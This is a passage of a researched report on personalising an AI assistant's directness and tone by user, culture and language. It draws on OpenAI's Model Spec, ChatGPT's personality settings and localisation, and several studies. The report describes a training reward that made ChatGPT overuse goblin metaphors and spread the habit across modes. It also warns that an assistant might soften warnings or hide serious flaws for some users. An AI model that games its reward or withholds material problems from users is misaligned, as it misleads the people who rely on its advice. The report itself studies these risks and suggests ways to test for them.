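Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control over personalisation. The law sets the outer limits, for example by banning content that incites genocide. Within those limits, each company adds its own restrictions on its models. Users can then personalise whatever both the law and the company allow, including the style and reading level of replies.

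In the meal-kit example, this would let the founder choose whether the assistant opens with praise or with the problem. The company would require the assistant to make clear in every version that each box loses six dollars, even to someone who asked for hints.

The simplest way to learn a user's preference is to ask. Having a new user choose between two honest versions of the same criticism would be more informative than asking a general question about style, because what people say they want can differ from what they choose. If the user's taste is stable, a single choice could be enough. The assistant should ask again when the task is very different, and let people skip the question.

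An assistant can also adapt without asking, using only what the user says in the current conversation. "Just tell me what's wrong" is a clear request for directness, and it reveals nothing about the user's origins. Other signals are ambiguous. A user who sounds upset after a blunt reply about their plan may want gentler wording, or may just be upset about the plan. If the assistant applies its guess only within that conversation, a wrong guess won't affect later ones.

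Users need a way to correct the assistant when it guesses their preferences wrong. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models disclose the assumptions they make about a user's identity and let the user change them. For directness, the assistant could say "I've kept this gentle. Would you like a blunter version?" This works only if the gentle reply already mentions any serious flaw, because a founder who doesn't know about a flaw in their plan has little reason to ask for more.

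Developers can check that facts and safety advice stay the same by giving every version of the assistant the same requests. They can then have readers who don't know which version wrote each reply record what it recommends and which risks it mentions. If one version included a necessary warning 95% of the time and another 90%, a developer would need about 430 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers should also vary the users' names, languages and stated backgrounds, since an assistant may soften its warnings for some users without being asked to.

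## What deployed assistants do about communication style

AI companies already have to choose how their commercial assistants communicate with hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has published the rules behind ChatGPT's default style, a guide to the settings users can change, and a policy on adapting the assistant to particular countries. Nearly everyone starts with the same default, and users who want a different style have to change it themselves.

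### Rules for the default style

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the rules by how easily they can be overridden. Guidelines rank lowest, and the assistant can depart from them because of context or a user's past conversations. It can depart from a user-level rule only if someone explicitly tells it to.

"Be clear and direct" is a guideline, so the assistant can be gentler when the situation calls for it. In the main example, the assistant should answer a question about the capital of France by naming Paris instead of describing the country. Directness here means getting to the point, which is different from stating an unwelcome verdict outright.

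OpenAI ranks honesty above communication style. Its user-level rules forbid white lies and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. When people ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not just praise them. OpenAI also says that personalisation and localisation in its own consumer products should never override any rule ranked above a guideline. A Korean version of ChatGPT could therefore be less direct than an American one, but it couldn't hide a serious flaw out of politeness.

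The examples show roughly how blunt OpenAI wants the default to be. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The approved reply praises the poem, suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern but says this is perfectly fine. The rejected reply doesn't mention the syllable pattern. In another example, a user is still grieving for a parent who died a year ago, and the rejected reply tells them they can either keep dwelling on it or move forward.

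By these standards, the blunt reply to the meal-kit founder is honest but could be kinder. The hint about investors is riskier, because a founder who misses it won't learn something that would change their view of the plan. The compromise reply, which opens with praise and then states the loss on every box, fits the standards best.

OpenAI also discourages guessing a user's culture from appearances. If someone on video in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes, the assistant should ask which cuisines they like instead of assuming a cuisine from their clothing. In voice conversations, the assistant shouldn't adopt a Nepalese accent because a user asks about Mount Everest. If the user then requests the accent, the assistant should use it without changing the content of its answer.

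But under these rules, the assistant can take account of what users reveal in other ways, including through their language and stated location. For example, it can answer a very casual greeting casually. It can also mention the political background of the phrase "all lives matter" when a user who has said they live in the United States asks about it, and leave that background out when someone asks a similar question in Korean.

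The written rules aren't a reliable guide to what users get, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow them. The company has also revised the document since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how the assistant describes its own limits. The notes list no change to the rules on directness or localisation.

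The default style changes more often, and people who never open the settings still get each change. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI adjusted the tone or phrasing of ChatGPT's everyday models at least five times. It made them more conversational in January and more measured in February, then cut back on caveats, "overly declarative" phrasing and teasers in March. In May, it made replies easier to read and less likely to be too long. OpenAI credits user feedback for some of these changes but doesn't break that feedback down by country in the notes.

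### Asking the public about the rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each person ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts. Three of the replies represented different opinions about how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

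The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Agreement could have varied widely between countries even with an average of 80%. If the Americans had agreed 90% of the time, for instance, everyone else would have averaged about 75%. The other 18 countries averaged only about 37 participants each, too few for reliable comparisons. The project also focused on values, so it shows little about how people want to be told that a business plan won't work.

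OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, put off others and rejected others, either on principle or because they were impractical. Its internal reviewers considered dangers that people ranking individual replies might not notice, such as large-scale political manipulation, and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions.

The project tried to act only on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", but leaves these to future research, which it suggests could define several defaults for people with different values. For now, the process has the same weakness as a pooled reward, because a minority that consistently disagrees can take part without changing the result.

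These participants aren't necessarily the people whose ratings train ChatGPT. OpenAI reports where the participants lived, but not where its regular raters live. The mix of raters can determine which style training favors, as it does in the two-group example. To judge whether this could happen to a real assistant, outsiders would need to know how many ratings came from each country, what languages they were in, and what instructions the raters received.

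### Personalities and tone controls

As of September 2026, ChatGPT users could keep the default style or choose from six other personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Candid would suit most of group A, since OpenAI recommends it for checking plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way". Friendly is warmer and helps users make their own decisions. None of the personalities is designed to imply criticism instead of stating it, so people in group B who want hints would have to ask for them.

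The labels aren't always a good guide to directness. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Professional reply says "yes, you're probably overthinking it", and the Friendly and Candid replies both open with "Probably". The Efficient personality is meant to give direct answers, but its curt reply says that an hour's silence isn't unusual and that the user can't conclude anything from it, which leaves the user to infer the "yes".

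Users can also adjust some qualities separately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headings, lists and emojis, but none for directness. Someone who wants criticism that is both plain and kind could combine the Candid personality with extra warmth.

A personality applies to all of a user's chats, including old ones, so it doesn't suit someone whose preferred style depends on the task. Instructions that person gives within a conversation can override the personality. Emails and other drafts follow the user's request and the context, and won't necessarily match the chosen personality.

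Only the Professional personality has a feature tied to particular languages. In languages whose verb forms vary with formality, it uses the forms suited to a workplace. This could help the Korean speakers in Chen and Wang's interviews, for whom formality and indirectness seemed closely linked. But they would also get business jargon and a more formal structure, whether or not they wanted them.

### Who benefits from a setting

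A setting only helps people who find and use it. OpenAI has published a usage figure for one personality, reporting that Nerdy, which has since been withdrawn, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. This doesn't show how many people chose Nerdy, because some people use ChatGPT much more than others. It also doesn't show how many chose a different personality.

The two-group example shows how much the default matters if few people change it. Suppose that everyone's taste is stable, so 60% of users always want the direct reply and 40% always want the hint. Suppose too that the assistant has a setting for each style, and that the same share of dissatisfied users switches whichever style is the default:

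| Dissatisfied users who switch | Users satisfied if the default is direct | Users satisfied if the default is hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 64% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If the default is direct and 10% of dissatisfied users change the setting, 82% of group A would be satisfied but only 37% of group B. The setting harms nobody and avoids guessing anyone's culture, but it leaves most of the gap between the groups in place unless many people use it. The gap would be wider if group B were less likely to find the setting, for example because they read the language of the menus less well.

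Settings can also affect people who don't use them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

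The goblin habit is harmless, but a habit of softening bad news could spread in the same way. A developer who trains one model to be gentle for group B should check that it still states problems outright for group A. Separate adapters or models would reduce this risk.

### Adapting to a country

OpenAI also plans to adapt ChatGPT to whole countries. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that few countries can build leading models themselves, so most will need to adapt an existing one. It says a local version should reflect a country's laws, accents, norms and values. Localisation can change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".

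That is a sensible limit, but a hint can mislead readers without stating anything false. To enforce the policy, OpenAI would need to test what local readers conclude from a reply, as well as whether its facts are correct.

OpenAI also doesn't explain in the policy how it would decide which tone suits a country. It describes requests from governments, whose idea of the national style may differ from what citizens choose for themselves. OpenAI promises to tell users when it adds information or removes it for legal reasons, but it doesn't specifically promise to tell them when it changes the tone. Users of a local version might not realise that its criticism was softer than usual.

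The first pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. It falls between a shared default and a separate local model, since OpenAI adapts its existing system instead of building a new one. The announcement doesn't mention collecting preference ratings from Estonians, so the pilot isn't evidence that local raters would produce a different level of directness.

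Some users do want more local adaptation. In a survey by the AI company Cohere, reported in *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), 63% of respondents said an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once. A German respondent complained about formality, and people who wrote in Hindi or Punjabi said Western ways of communicating could make replies seem impolite. Cohere recommends matching formality and directness to the user's culture.

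The survey had only 81 respondents. Cohere recruited them through social media and research communities, and half worked in technology or engineering. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The violations also ranged from tone to accounts of history, so the 63% doesn't measure demand for a different level of directness.

### Changes with the language of the prompt

An assistant's style can vary by language even if it has no local version. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes an experiment with ChatGPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave both models standard psychological measures in English and Chinese and collected 100 responses to each measure in each language.

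In Chinese, both models emphasised relationships more and the individual less than they did in English, and their explanations of behaviour drew more on context. When asked to help choose an insurance slogan, they were also more likely to recommend one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

This is good evidence that the language of a prompt can change more than the wording of the answer, but the experiment didn't measure directness. A model whose questionnaire answers favor harmony might still state criticism plainly, just as people's values don't reliably predict how they talk. Won and Hu's tests of advice are more relevant, because models recommended confronting the other person less often in languages other than English.

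When the MIT Sloan researchers also asked the models to answer in English as a Chinese person, the answers shifted towards those the models gave in Chinese. In Won and Hu's study, personas changed the advice much less than the language did, perhaps because models can adopt a culture's values on a questionnaire more easily than they can reproduce its way of giving advice.

Adapting style to the language of the conversation requires no setting and no record of a user's nationality, but it misses people who use an assistant in their second language. In Cohere's survey, almost 90% of respondents whose main language wasn't English said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. A Korean speaker who switches to English would get the model's English style.

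### Comparing models from the outside

The choice of model can also affect the style of the answer. For *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about India, South Korea, Turkey, China, Russia, the Philippines and the United States. They had three models answer every question and classified the answers with FRANZ, a system that uses language models to judge whether an answer is written from the perspective of a cultural insider, generalises about groups, or uses human-like expressions such as empathy. Llama, one of the three models, also judged everything except generalisations, which a larger version of Llama judged.

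The three models usually answered as outsiders, without generalising about groups or sounding human, but they differed in fairly consistent ways. In nearly every combination of country and topic tested, Ministral was the most likely to speak as an insider. It was also usually the most likely to generalise, while Gemma usually used the most validating language. People asking different models the same question could therefore get answers in noticeably different styles.

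These were small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading commercial assistants. The comparisons between countries are also much weaker than those between models, because people asked different questions in each country's forums. Answers about one country could show more empathy only because its forum had more questions about personal problems.

FRANZ also checks whether answers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which are to be truthful, relevant and clear and to give the right amount of information. Gemma followed the maxims most often. But Pawar and colleagues warn that the maxims reflect Western norms, and that a judge could mark down indirectness that is appropriate locally. The hint to the meal-kit founder might fail for being unclear or incomplete, even if a reader understood and preferred it. A developer who chose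 models by this measure could favour directness without asking any users what they prefer.

The judges also made mistakes. For each task, two people checked the judge's labels on 150 question-answer pairs. On relevance, one agreed with the judge only 51% of the time and the other 73%. Empathy and insider status tended to appear together, but this may be partly because the judges could count a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" as evidence of both.

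Even a perfect measurement of an assistant's style wouldn't show where the style came from. If ChatGPT is gentler in Korean than in English, that may be because Korean raters preferred gentler replies. The model could also have learned the style from Korean text before anyone rated its answers, or a written rule could have produced it. Or the style could come from instructions that OpenAI adds to each conversation, which is how the company changed the default personality in January 2026.

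Outside tests can provide evidence for or against some of these explanations. ChatGPT and ERNIE come from different companies but shifted in the same direction in Chinese, which fits the MIT Sloan researchers' view that models absorb cultural patterns from text. But Chinese-speaking raters could have pushed both models the same way. Christian and colleagues had better evidence for tracing some reward models' values to the underlying language models, because they could compare the models before and after training and run the training themselves.

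OpenAI could find the cause of the goblins because its staff had similar access. They compared answers with and without goblins from the same training tasks and found a reward signal that favoured answers that mentioned them. A developer could run a similar comparison to find out whether raters made an assistant more or less direct, by training copies of one model on ratings from different countries while keeping the prompts, written rules and all other training the same.
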